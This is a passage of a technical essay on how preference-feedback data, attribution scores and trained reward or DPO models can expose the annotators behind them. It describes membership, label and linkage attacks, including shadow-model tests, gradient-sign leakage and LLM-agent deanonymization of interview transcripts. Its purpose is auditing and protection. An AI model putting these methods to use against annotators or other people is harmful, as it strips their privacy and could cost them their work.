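| Public, full list for a published dataset with user IDs | Every item, linked by person | A score for each person, by simple addition |
| Public, summary by group | Perhaps who belongs to the group | The group's average, which is close to personal data if the group is tiny |
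| Annotator, own score | Her own items and choices | Hints about what other annotators chose |

A developer already has the training data, so attribution doesn't help it learn who was in the data. But the attribution scores are new to the developer, and they make the data much easier to search. With the right target, a query tool could take seconds to return the items from an annotator who dislikes answers that favour immigration. Nobody at a company would read 169,352 comparisons to identify that person.

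The vendor can turn an ID into a name using only its payment records, so I expect the most direct harm here, through lost work.

 

The scores are a poor basis for such decisions. In the ten-comparison model, the two people with the largest scores were the ones who resisted the length bias, so a vendor that dismissed the highest-scoring workers would remove them first. The ranking also depends on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a developer who wanted to blame a faulty model on a vendor's workers could try several methods and send only the table that best supported the accusation.

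Reports also reach people they were not meant for. Several of the attacks that Oksuz and colleagues review start from an explanation that a service produced for someone else, which the attacker stole, intercepted or found shared online. In one of these attacks, described in *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics* (2024), the attacker sends their own data to the service, learns how the scores depend on the data, and uses this to reconstruct another customer's data from stolen scores. Those scores measured the importance of each part of an input, not of each training record, but reports containing either kind of score can leak and be misused.

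### Records that return themselves

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), Shokri, Strobel and Zick conducted the first extensive study of what explanations reveal about training data. Among other things, they tested a tool that explains a model's prediction for a queried record by showing the training records that most influenced it. They trained logistic regression classifiers on three datasets: 2,000 hospital records, 2,000 records from Adult (a standard dataset for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000), and 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. To get exact influence values, they deleted each training record in turn, retrained the model, and measured the change in its loss on the queried record.

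An attacker who suspects that a record was in the training data can submit it as a query and check whether the tool returns the same record.

| Training records that revealed themselves | 1 record shown | 5 shown | 10 shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 33% | 63% | 75% |
| Adult | 10% | 21% | 28% |
| Dogs and fish | 16% | 24% | 28% |

The tool only shows training records, so there are no false positives. A record it doesn't show may still have been in the training data. With larger datasets, the share of records it revealed fell slowly enough that the number revealed kept rising.

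Besides an attacker who already holds a record, Shokri and colleagues tested one who starts with none and tries to reconstruct the dataset. The attacker queries a random point and receives the most influential record and its influence. By querying nearby points that return the same record, the attacker can calculate how the model would change without it, then find a region of inputs where that record has no influence. A query in that region returns a different record. Each record found reduces the remaining search space by one dimension, so the attack finds roughly as many records as the data have features.

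The attack recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 photographs (99.4%), each of which had 2,048 features, more than the number of photographs. It recovered only 4.6% of the records in the Adult dataset, which had 104 features, and 4.0% of those in the hospital data, which had 127.

A cruder attack submits each returned record as the next query, but it soon stalls because the same few records keep coming back. With five records shown, the most frequently returned photograph appeared in the results for 1,069 of the 1,800 training images on average, while 1,364 photographs never appeared. About 24% did appear, the same share that appeared in the results for their own query, so the two groups probably contain mostly the same photographs.

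### Why unusual choices are exposed

The ten-comparison model shows how the same few records can rank highest whichever comparison an auditor asks about. Suppose an auditor asks which comparisons most affect the model's loss on one of the eight that favoured the longer response. Each of those eight scores 0.025, and each of the two dissenting comparisons scores −0.1. If the auditor asks about a dissenting comparison instead, the two dissenting comparisons score 0.4 each and the other eight score −0.1 each. A tool that shows the two largest scores in absolute size returns the two dissenters both times. The other eight annotators don't appear because their comparisons agree, so deleting any one of them changes little.

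Shokri and colleagues found much the same with real records. The tool consistently returned pictures of other animals eating fish. Birds made up 0.6% of the images, and 84% of them were among the five records the tool showed for their own predictions, compared with 24% of all images. The same was true of every child under ten in the hospital data, but these children made up 0.2% of the data, or only about four in each training set. In the Adult dataset, the rate was 40% for Asian and Pacific Islander people and 21% overall.

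But belonging to a small group was not enough to expose a record. Black people made up 10% of the Adult data, and only 16% of their records revealed themselves, which was below average. For people under 20, the rate was 1%. Shokri and colleagues explain that group membership helped the model predict these people's incomes. Only 12% of the Black people in the data earned more than $50,000, compared with 25% overall, and almost nobody under 20 did. In the hospital data, rates for different ethnic groups ranged only from 60% to 70%.

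This suggests that an annotator's exposure depends on how poorly the rest of the data predict their choices. An annotator from a small religious community who mostly agrees with everyone else would be fairly well hidden, while a member of the majority with eccentric opinions would not. Minority annotators are at particular risk on prompts where their group's views differ from the majority's, and their choices on those prompts also reveal the most about them.

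*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) shows mathematically that, for linear models, a record's exposure to membership inference depends on its loss and its leverage, a measure of how unusual its features are. In preference data, an unexpected choice gives a high loss, and a prompt in a language that few other annotators used would probably give high leverage.

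A few training examples can have influence scores far from the rest. In *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) computed influence scores for 100 training images in a small network. Most were close to zero, but a few were orders of magnitude larger; the paper gives 10 against 0.00001 as an example. Removing the text and IDs from a full list of scores does not hide these outliers. An annotator who remembers disagreeing with everyone about a strange prompt could make a good guess at which score is hers, and so could a colleague who remembers the argument.

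Publishing the bottom of a ranking is no safer than publishing the top. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Shapley Value in Data Analytics*, the records with the lowest Shapley values tend to be mislabelled, corrupted or outliers. A published list of the "least valuable" annotators would therefore include both careless people and unusual ones.

### Giving each annotator only their own score

An auditor might tell each annotator only their own score instead of publishing a list. Fu and colleagues call this per-record release and treat it as a separate privacy problem from central release, where one reader gets every score and each annotator's data needs protection from that reader. In per-record release, an annotator already knows her own items, so her score can depend freely on them, and only the other annotators' data needs protection from her. A method that is safe for giving out single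 scores is generally not safe for publishing all of them.

Even a single score contains information about other people. In the ten-comparison model, an agreeing item scores exactly $-1/8$ because eight people chose the longer response, and a dissenting item scores $+1/2$ because two people chose the shorter one. An annotator who knows the method and receives $+1/2$ can infer that exactly one other person chose as she did, because without that person's item her score would have been $+1$.

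*Threshold KNN-Shapley* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits how a record's value depends on the other records in the data. In the paper's data market, a server sends each owner a score for their record. The server uses KNN-Shapley, which computes Shapley values for a classifier that labels a new record by a vote among the $K$ most similar training records. Suppose $K=1$ and only one training record leads to the right answer on a test question. In the simplest version of the score, that record gets 1. If the data contain an identical record, each gets 1/2. Someone who wants to know whether a target record is in the data can therefore submit a copy and check its score. In this example, 1/2 instead of 1 would suggest that the target is there.

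1. The attacker samples records from a similar population as a stand-in for the server's data, called a shadow dataset.
2. The attacker computes the copy's value in the shadow dataset, once with the target record present and once without it.
3. Repeating this with 32 shadow datasets gives an average and a spread for each case.
4. The attacker submits the copy to the real server and receives its value, $\phi$.
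5. The attacker compares how probable $\phi$ is in the two cases:

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\phi \mid \text{target present})}{p(\phi \mid \text{target absent})}$$

A high ratio suggests the target record is in the data. Wang and colleagues tried the attack on nine small datasets with eight values of $K$, using 200 records that were on the server and 200 that were not. The AUC ranged from 0.50, which is equivalent to guessing, to 0.77. It averaged about 0.58 and exceeded 0.7 in only two of the 72 combinations of dataset and $K$. They present the attack as a proof of concept and do not claim it is the best possible one.

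An average AUC of 0.58 is weak evidence that a typical record is at risk, but an attacker may still be able to identify a few records almost with certainty. Oksuz and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags at most 1% of non-members.

Annotators can also pool the scores they receive. The scores in the ten-comparison model sum to zero, so nine annotators who share theirs can calculate the tenth person's score and determine that person's choice from its sign.

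### Scores can expose the people behind the validation set

A newer attack threatens people whose data never went into the model. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) examines a setting in which developers use a small private dataset to pick useful training examples from a public pool, in this case 12.8 million captioned images. The developers score each public image by how well it suits the private data. The attacker sees the scores, knows the method, and holds a set of candidate records, some of which were in the private dataset.

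One method scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image. The attacker computes each candidate image's similarity to the same public image. A candidate whose similarity equals the score was almost certainly in the private dataset, and a candidate with a higher similarity cannot have been, because it would have raised the score. With 1,000 target images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack identified 98.4% of the private dataset's members at a 1% false-positive rate. It missed private images that were not the closest match for any public image, which made up 98% of the private images in one medical dataset.

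The other method was TRAK, averaged over the private images. Averaging hid members of large private datasets almost completely, with an AUC near 0.5. With only 1,000 target images, however, the attack found every member at a 1% false-positive rate. Each public score is an average of contributions that the attacker can calculate for every candidate, so many scores give the attacker many equations for working out which candidates were included.

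The attacker could recover the private images that had influenced a nearest-neighbour selection even when only the selected images were published, without scores. Leaving out the most vulnerable private records made others vulnerable.

In a reward model audit, the validation set serves as the private dataset. As few as 50 comparisons were enough for Min and colleagues. A set that small is convenient for auditors, but averaging protects people least when there are few comparisons. If a company published attribution scores for an open preference dataset, computed against comparisons that a few trusted experts labelled privately, the scores could reveal which comparisons those experts judged. An attacker would need the reward model's weights to compute the gradients, and a good list of candidate comparisons. Wahdany and colleagues tested image data, so how well this would work on a reward model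 is unknown.

### How much of this carries over to large reward models

Shokri and colleagues' experiments are closer to reward modelling than they look. Reward models usually end in a linear layer that turns a list of features into a score. If a developer trained only that layer, the Bradley-Terry loss would be logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 such features, so the reconstruction attack could in principle recover about 4,096 comparisons, or 2.4% of HH-RLHF.

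In practice, the attack would probably reach far fewer. The attack on the photographs set the values of the 2,048 features directly, whereas someone querying a reward model has to find text that produces the right features. Developers also usually train many more weights than the last layer, and auditors estimate influence instead of retraining for every item. Estimates that change from one training run to the next would make the attacker's equations unreliable. None of this stops the simpler attack, which works because a tool prints the highest-ranking items and an unusual annotator's items rank high for many queries.

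An attacker who wants to test for a particular feedback item may not have its text, because prompts and responses are often private and an outsider is unlikely to guess them word for word. Other annotators are more likely to have it. In datasets such as HelpSteer3 and PrivacyAlign, several people judged the same responses, so each had seen the text of their colleagues' items and lacked only the colleagues' choices.

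A signed attribution score can reveal which response a colleague chose, even if the tool hides the choice itself. For example, a tool might score the colleague's item by how much deleting it would raise the model's loss on "Response 1 is better" for the same pair of responses. The score is positive if the colleague chose Response 1 and negative if they chose Response 2.

The same overlap makes the attack by Wang and colleagues more relevant to preference data than its 200-record datasets suggest. In a dataset of 100,000 unrelated records, one record would normally have little effect on another's score. But judgements of the same pair are near-duplicates, so they affect one another's scores however large the dataset is. An annotator who received a score for one item might learn whether the others agreed with her. The full attack would take little compute if the auditor used nearest-neighbour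 scores, but a lot with influence functions, because the attacker would have to train and score a reward model for each shadow dataset. If the developer merges the judgements before training, as NVIDIA's function does, there are no separate scores to release.

Published attacks provide little evidence of how outsiders could exploit influence scores for training records. Among the 25 studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, only one attack used such scores. It relied on self-influence, the effect of a record on the model's loss on that same record. Computing self-influence requires access to the model and its training data, and an attacker with that access usually has the records already and doesn't need to infer that they were used in training. For developers and auditors, the more realistic danger is that a table listing annotators by code reaches someone who can match the codes to names.

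## Testing whether a piece of feedback can be detected in the trained model

Someone who can query a trained model may be able to work out which feedback items went into it, even without seeing any attribution scores. To measure how much more an attribution report would reveal, an auditor should first run a membership inference test on the model itself and use the result as the baseline.

These tests work because a model usually fits the items it trained on better than similar items it did not train on. In the simplest test, a low loss on an item is a sign that the item was in the training data. Preference data allow a sharper test, because each item has two responses and training pushes them in opposite directions.

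### Comparing the model before and after preference training

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, built such a test and called it PREMIA. It needs the language model after preference training, $\pi_\theta$, and a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same model before that training. The attacker already has the text of a comparison and wants to know whether it was in the training data. For each response $y$ to the prompt $x$, the attacker computes how much more likely the response has become:

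$$\rho_y = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Training on a comparison should raise this ratio for the chosen response and lower it for the rejected one. The score for the whole comparison is the difference:

$$\Delta\rho = \rho_{\text{chosen}} - \rho_{\text{rejected}}$$

If $\Delta\rho$ exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the model was trained on the comparison. For example, if training made the chosen response 1.5 times as likely and the rejected response 0.6 times as likely, then $\Delta\rho=0.9$. On a comparison that was not in the training data, the model can apply only the general preferences it has learned, so the ratios might be 1.2 and 0.9, which gives $\Delta\rho=0.3$. A threshold of 0.5 would classify both comparisons correctly.

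DPO is an obvious target for this test because its loss depends on these same ratios, so the attacker measures almost exactly what training increased. PPO trains the language model only on the reward model's scores for its own responses, never on the annotators' comparisons.

Feng and colleagues measured the test's AUC on two datasets. One contains pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, with the answer that got more votes marked as preferred. The other contains pairs of texts based on IMDB film reviews, with the more positive text marked as preferred.

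| AUC for the whole comparison | Stack Exchange, DPO | Stack Exchange, PPO | IMDB, DPO | IMDB, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Open-LLaMA 7B | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The attack works much better when the attacker has both responses. For Mistral-7B on Stack Exchange, the AUC was 0.80 with the chosen response alone, 0.76 with the rejected one alone, and 0.93 with both. Six older attacks designed for ordinary text reached only 0.54 to 0.60 on the chosen responses. The attacker doesn't need the exact earlier version of the model. With the 3B Open-LLaMA as the reference for the 7B one, the AUC on Stack Exchange was 0.88 instead of 0.91.

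The gap between the two datasets matters more for annotators than the differences between models. On IMDB, Mistral-7B could distinguish the chosen text from the rejected one more than 90% of the time after a fifth of one pass through the data. "Prefer the positive text" is an easy rule to learn, and a model that has learned it treats seen and unseen pairs alike. No comparable rule predicts which of two programming answers will get more votes, so the model can fit many of those pairs only by memorizing them. If the same holds for hired annotators, a trained model exposes unusual judgements more than predictable ones, as attribution output does.

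### What PREMIA leaves open

No hired annotator made any of these judgements. The closest test on paid workers' choices is in *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, where Yang, Liu and Li (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, with DPO on comparisons from HH-RLHF. They replaced the ratios with average log-probabilities per token, which is sensible because a 1% shift on each of 200 tokens multiplies into a sevenfold shift in the probability of the whole response. The AUC was 0.80 after only 100 training steps. But each of the three runs had at most 100 training items to detect, and the AUC varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.06.

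Yang and colleagues also show that a lower overall AUC does not necessarily mean better privacy. When they mixed in a large number of synthetic comparisons, the overall AUC dropped from 0.80 to 0.60, but the AUC for the original comparisons was still 0.81. The overall figure fell because the test could hardly detect the synthetic comparisons.

PPO's low figures apply only to the language model. Other work on reinforcement learning suggests that they are partly real. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained Qwen2-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions left a difference of 0.16 nats (natural-log units) between solutions the model had seen and ones it had not. Reinforcement learning, with a reward that checked only the final answer, left a difference below 0.01 nats. But a test for memorised text may be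 the wrong test. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) can still detect problems used in training from how the model's rewards and behaviour have changed relative to a reference model.

The reward model, by contrast, trains directly on the annotators' choices. Nobody seems to have published a membership attack on a reward model. I expect it to leak more like a DPO model than a PPO-trained one, because reward models and DPO models both train on the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. However, a reward model gives an attacker less information, because it outputs one number per response instead of a probability for every token. A company that keeps its reward model private and releases only a PPO-trained language model probably exposes its annotators much less than one that publishes the reward model's weights.

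### Training with and without the item

A low loss on an item can mean that the model memorized it or that the item was easy to predict even without training on it. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) distinguishes these cases by estimating what the loss would have been if the model had not been trained on the item.

1. The attacker trains many models that imitate the target, called shadow models, some with the item in their training data and some without it.
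2. For each one, the attacker records the probability $p$ that the model gives to the item's true label, and converts it to $\phi=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which tends to follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each group of models and takes the ratio of the two densities at the target model's $\phi$, the same comparison as in the attack on KNN-Shapley scores.

A cheaper version trains only models without the item and asks whether the target's $\phi$ is surprisingly high for such a model.

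LiRA suits reward models well. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, $p=\sigma(\text{score gap})$, so $\phi$ is the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. An attacker needs two scores from the reward model for each item and doesn't need to see a probability.

The ten-comparison model shows why models trained without the item matter. The loss on a dissenting item is 1.61 if the model trained on it and 2.20 if it did not. For an agreeing item, the two losses are 0.22 and 0.25. A fixed loss threshold such as 1.0 would therefore classify every dissenting item as unseen and every agreeing item as seen, whether or not the model trained on them. LiRA avoids this by comparing the same item's results in models trained with and without it. Training on a dissenting item moves its score gap by 0.693, against 0.134 for an agreeing item, so the dissenting item is about five times easier to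 detect if the noise between training runs is the same for both.

*Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* introduces LiRA-J, a version of LiRA for preference data. It compares the common post-training methods across several datasets and model families, examines how regularisation affects the risk of membership inference, and concludes that developers should audit aligned models with tests made for preference data.

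How well strong attacks work depends heavily on how the model was trained. *Exploring the limits of strong membership* (2025) trained over 4,000 GPT-2-like models, with up to a billion weights, and ran LiRA on datasets of over 50 million texts. The attack beat chance on pretrained language models, but reached an AUC of 0.7 only under atypical training conditions. Feng and colleagues' much higher figures for DPO are consistent with this result, because preference datasets are hundreds of times smaller and, under a bound they derive, smaller training sets carry a higher risk.

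Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that earlier evaluations overstated how well LiRA works. In those evaluations, the target models were overconfident on their training data. Researchers set the detection threshold using the target's own training records, which an outsider doesn't have. They also assumed that half of all candidates were members, and seldom checked whether a second run would flag the same records. Jebreel and colleagues removed these advantages but gave their attacker 256 shadow models, and tested classifiers for images and purchase records. Ordinary measures against overfitting weakened the attack considerably without reducing the classifiers' accuracy, and starting from a pretrained model weakened it further.

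Reward models normally start from a pretrained language model too, but this is only slightly reassuring, because the DPO models that PREMIA attacked successfully started from one as well.

At very low false alarm rates, the records that LiRA flagged changed a great deal from one training run to the next, while the ranking of all records by likelihood ratio was steadier. A developer who runs the test once and removes only items from the flagged annotators will probably protect the wrong people, because the next model will expose others.

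### What an alarm is worth

AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that no attacker would use. Suppose an attacker can identify 4% of the training items with no false alarms and has no information about the rest. The AUC is $0.04 + 0.96\times0.5 = 0.52$, the same as PREMIA's result for Mistral-7B under PPO. Feng and colleagues report only AUCs, so their PPO figures are compatible with either a harmless model or one that completely exposes 4% of its training items. Measuring the detection rate at a low false alarm rate would distinguish the two, and *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) gives 0.1% as an example of such a false alarm rate.

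Even a good detection rate can produce mostly wrong accusations. Take a test that detects 10% of members ($T$) with a false alarm rate of 1% ($F$). If a share $b$ of the candidates are really members, the precision, or the share of alarms that are correct, is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{bT}{bT+(1-b)F}$$

| Members among 10,000 candidates | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
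| 5,000 | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| 100 | 10 | 99 | 9% |

All three rows use the same test. The top row corresponds to the usual evaluation design, which has equal numbers of members and non-members. An outsider who tries thousands of guessed comparisons on a reward model is more likely to be in the situation of the bottom row, where ten out of eleven alarms are false. For someone with inside knowledge, a much higher share of the guesses will be members. A former annotator who remembers which prompts were in the queue hardly needs a membership test to know that they went into training.

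Low precision protects people only if the attacker knows about it. An employer who runs such a test on a list of staff to find out who has been doing annotation work on the side might believe every positive result.

### When the choice is the secret

That former annotator would want to know what her colleagues chose, as would anyone who has a public list of prompts and responses without the labels. Working out the missing choice is called label inference.

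Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, tested an attacker who knows the prompt and both responses and can query the trained model. The attacker guesses the choice by checking which response the model favours. A good guess doesn't prove a leak, however. If one response is polite and correct and the other is gibberish, anybody could guess the choice without the model. Nor does it count as a leak of one person's choice if the model has learned what people like in general. Jiang and colleagues subtract both effects. Writing $A$ for the attacker's accuracy, they compute

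$$\big[A_{\text{trained}}-A_{\text{prior}}\big]_{\text{training items}}-\big[A_{\text{trained}}-A_{\text{prior}}\big]_{\text{held-out items}}$$

where the prior model is one that never trained on the preference labels. Suppose the prior model guesses 55% of choices correctly everywhere, and the trained model guesses 65% of held-out choices and 75% of training choices. The first ten points of improvement are general learning, and only the other ten come from remembering particular choices.

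After one pass of ordinary DPO, this advantage was 9.8 percentage points on HH-RLHF and 7.4 on a set of Reddit post summaries, both labelled by people, and 9.6 on UltraFeedback. Training methods that add noise to hide the choices reduced it to about one point or less.

Ten points is an average, and it can arise in very different ways. An attacker who would otherwise be right 65% of the time could gain ten points by becoming slightly more confident about every item, or by becoming certain about two items in seven and learning nothing about the rest. For this reason, *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) adds a measure based on ratios, which detects rare cases where the attacker's belief changes drastically. Like the paper's other measure, it accounts for what an attacker could guess from the features alone. Among feedback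 items, these cases are likely to be the surprising choices, which an attacker would have guessed wrong without the model.

The fine-tuning that usually precedes DPO can also leak annotators' choices. Developers often fine-tune the model on the preferred responses first, and Jiang and colleagues point out that this already makes the model favour those choices. An auditor who uses the fine-tuned model as the reference measures only the leak that DPO added. To measure the whole leak, the auditor has to use the model from before both steps as the reference.

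Jiang and colleagues also work out how a choice enters the gradient, and the result carries over to reward models. Let $v=\nabla r(x,A)-\nabla r(x,B)$, which anyone with the model and the text can compute, and let $P$ be the model's probability that people prefer response $A$. The item's gradient is

$$-(1-P)\,v \ \text{ if the annotator chose } A, \qquad +P\,v \ \text{ if she chose } B.$$

Both $P$ and $1-P$ are positive, so the sign reveals the choice with certainty. Attribution tools often store these gradients. Compressing them doesn't hide the sign from someone who knows the random shuffle and sign flips, because that person can compress $v$ in the same way and compare the two. A leaked gradient store is therefore much worse than a leaked model, which only helps an attacker make better guesses.

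*Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) describes another way to run a label test, in which the auditor gives the attacker an item with either its real training label or a plausible substitute, and the attacker has to tell which it is. The attacker may abstain, and does best to guess only where the two labels are likely to differ. In datasets such as PrivacyAlign, where several people judged each prompt, the auditor can use as a substitute the answer of an annotator whose judgement was left out of the training data.

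### Testing a whole person's contribution

User inference tests whether a model was trained on any data from a particular person. An attacker has 1,470 chances to detect an annotator who contributed 1,470 comparisons. In the easier form of the test, the attacker has some of the annotator's feedback items from the training data and pools their scores. In the harder form, the attacker has only other choices she made, perhaps on a different project, and relies on her judging in a recognisable way.

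An attacker can strengthen a weak signal quickly by pooling scores from many items. Suppose a single item can be detected with an AUC of 0.55, the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, and the items are independent. Averaging $n$ scores then increases the distance between the curves, relative to their width, by a factor of $\sqrt n$.

| Items per person | Example | AUC for the person |
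|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.55 |
| 6 | PrivacyAlign | 0.62 |
| 19 | Median in PRISM | 0.71 |
| 67 | Median in Community Alignment | 0.85 |
| 1,470 | Average in HH-RLHF | Above 0.999 |

The last figure overstates the risk because one person's items are not independent. If their scores have a correlation of only 0.05, 1,470 items provide about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the AUC falls to 0.71. Nobody has measured this correlation for annotators, so the true risk for a prolific annotator could be almost anywhere between 0.71 and that figure.

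Pooling related records has made membership inference more accurate in at least one setting, robot control. *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Attacks on single records had AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95, and pooling the records of a whole movement sequence raised the AUC to nearly 1. Steps within one movement have much more in common than an annotator's judgements of unrelated prompts, so this result is only an analogy for pooling an annotator's judgements.

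### Running the test

The timing of the audit matters more than the choice of attack. If the developer held no feedback out of training, an auditor who arrives afterward has no clean comparison group. Newly collected feedback will differ from the training feedback in its prompts, its dates and the models that wrote the responses, so a test may detect those differences instead of membership in the training set.

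The other obstacle is the compute needed to train shadow models. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software framework for privacy audits, includes both LiRA and RMIA, a newer attack that does better than LiRA when the auditor can train only one or two shadow models. An auditor who can't train any can still use rougher estimates. Jebreel and colleagues found that the ratio of a classifier's held-out loss to its training loss closely tracks LiRA's success. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) finds that the AUC of the simple loss test is a suitable estimate of vulnerability for models like GPT-2, in which training lowers the loss a little on most examples instead of drastically on a few. Neither study used reward models.

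With the developer's cooperation, a full test could go as follows.

1. Before training, set aside a random sample of items and, separately, everything from a random sample of annotators. Keep all judgements of the same two responses on the same side, because a near-duplicate in the training data can make a held-out item look like a member.
2. Make the samples large enough. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used 1,000 training items and 1,000 held-out ones in a PREMIA-style test. A 1% false alarm rate then means ten items, which is usable, but 0.1% means a single item. Measuring that rate takes 10,000 or more.
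3. Train the shadow models on random halves of the data. Each item is then in about half of the models, so one set of models serves to test every item.
4. Use score gaps to test the reward model and probability ratios to test the language model. Include every version that people outside the company will be able to query.
5. Set the thresholds on the shadow models alone, then apply them to the real one.
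6. Report the share of members detected at false alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, and the precision for several plausible base rates. Repeat the training with different random seeds and report the spread.
7. Pool the scores for each annotator and compare them with the pooled scores of the annotators who were held out entirely. Report how detection rates vary between people, particularly for those with many items or unusual choices. Keep the table of names or codes internal, since it is a list of the people who are easiest to find.
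8. Run the label test as well, and subtract what the attacker could guess from the text and from the model's general preferences.
9. Give the same attacker the attribution output that the auditor plans to release, and run everything again with the same candidates and number of queries. If the attacker detected 2% of members from the model alone and now detects 12%, the release is responsible for the extra ten points.

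## Testing whether feedback can be tied to a person, a view or a demographic trait

A membership test might show that a reward model was trained on annotator 4417's items, but not who annotator 4417 is. Identifying the annotator requires a second source that names them and overlaps with the feedback record enough to match the two. Researchers call this matching linkage, and the best-known case involved film ratings.

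### Film ratings with the names removed

In October 2006, Netflix published about 100 million movie ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. It removed all identifying information and told customers that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own ratings in the data. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that this claim was wrong.

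The attacker knows a few films that someone rated, along with the approximate ratings and dates. An algorithm compares this information with every record in the dataset and adds points for each film that fits. Films that few people rated earn more points because they rule out more people. The algorithm declares a match only if the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. Eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, with dates accurate to two weeks, were enough to single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%.

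Narayanan and Shmatikov used public film ratings on the Internet Movie Database to identify the Netflix records of known users. The rest of those records revealed the users' apparent political preferences.

The attack works because the data are sparse. Each subscriber rated a small part of a large catalogue, and most records had no close match among the other 480,000. Many people also publish opinions on films under their own names, which gives an attacker something to match the records against. Feedback data are sparse too, but they lack a public counterpart because almost nobody publishes which of two chatbot responses they preferred.

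### What people write about themselves

Text can be linked to a person without a matching dataset, because a language model can turn it into web searches. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried this on interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and Anthropic redacted some details.

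Lermen and colleagues used transcripts to try to identify the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. A language model first summarised each transcript as a profile of the speaker. An agent with web search then looked for people who fitted the profile, checked the evidence, and either named someone or abstained. It named 11 people and abstained or refused in the other 22 cases. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and two wrong, a precision of 82%, but they could check the names only by comparing transcripts with public profiles. Because the sample is small, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%.

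For matching two large sets of accounts, they used a pipeline with four stages:

1. Extract: a language model turns each person's posts into a summary of identifying details.
2. Search: the summaries become numerical vectors, and the attacker retrieves the most similar candidates.
3. Reason: a stronger model compares the shortlisted candidates and picks one or none.
4. Calibrate: a confidence score determines which matches to report, so the attacker can choose how many errors to accept.

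The pipeline was tested on matching 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, after names and links were removed from the accounts. It found the right account for 45.1% of the profiles at 99% precision, from about 89,000 candidates. An adapted version of the Netflix attack found 0.1%. These users had publicly linked their own accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

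In an earlier test, Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, matched six of 24 scientists' interview transcripts to specific publications, for less than $0.50 and in about four minutes each. Some of those publications were theses, which have a single author. Anonymity mattered because some interviewees had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of raw transcripts and had been advised not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

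Match rates are lower across the whole dataset. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified matches for 43 of the 1,250 transcripts, or 3.4%. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counted 53, including cases where the evidence pointed to a small group such as a paper's authors. Neither count can be confirmed, because only Anthropic could know who the participants were.

These results apply to annotators to the extent that annotators write about themselves. The interviewer had asked scientists to describe a recent project from idea to publication. A HelpSteer3 rationale saying that a response "needs some improvements" contains nothing that would help someone find the writer through a search engine. But specialists often justify a judgement by citing their experience, and "I ran trials of this drug in Leeds for six years and the dose is wrong" could be enough to identify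 the writer. Prompts that annotators compose themselves, as PRISM's participants did, are riskier because people tend to ask about their own jobs, families and illnesses.

Masking names often doesn't prevent identification. Wen and Li used standard software to mask the named entities in 143 synthetic transcripts whose speakers at least one of 12 attackers had already identified. At least one attacker still identified the speaker in 85.3% of them. Most of the identifying information was in ordinary phrases, such as a role, a project and a span of years mentioned together. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing the attackers' average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some reasoning models detected the resulting contradictions, classified them as transcription errors, and still named the right person.

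Text that was safe when a company released it may become unsafe later. GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) used web search to identify 42% of speakers in the unmasked versions of these 143 transcripts, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95%.

### Singling out an annotator from choices alone

An attacker who already knows enough of an annotator's choices to rule out everyone else can identify her from a list of choices alone, even though the list contains no text to search for. The attacker might be a colleague who discussed the work with her, or a vendor with its own logs.

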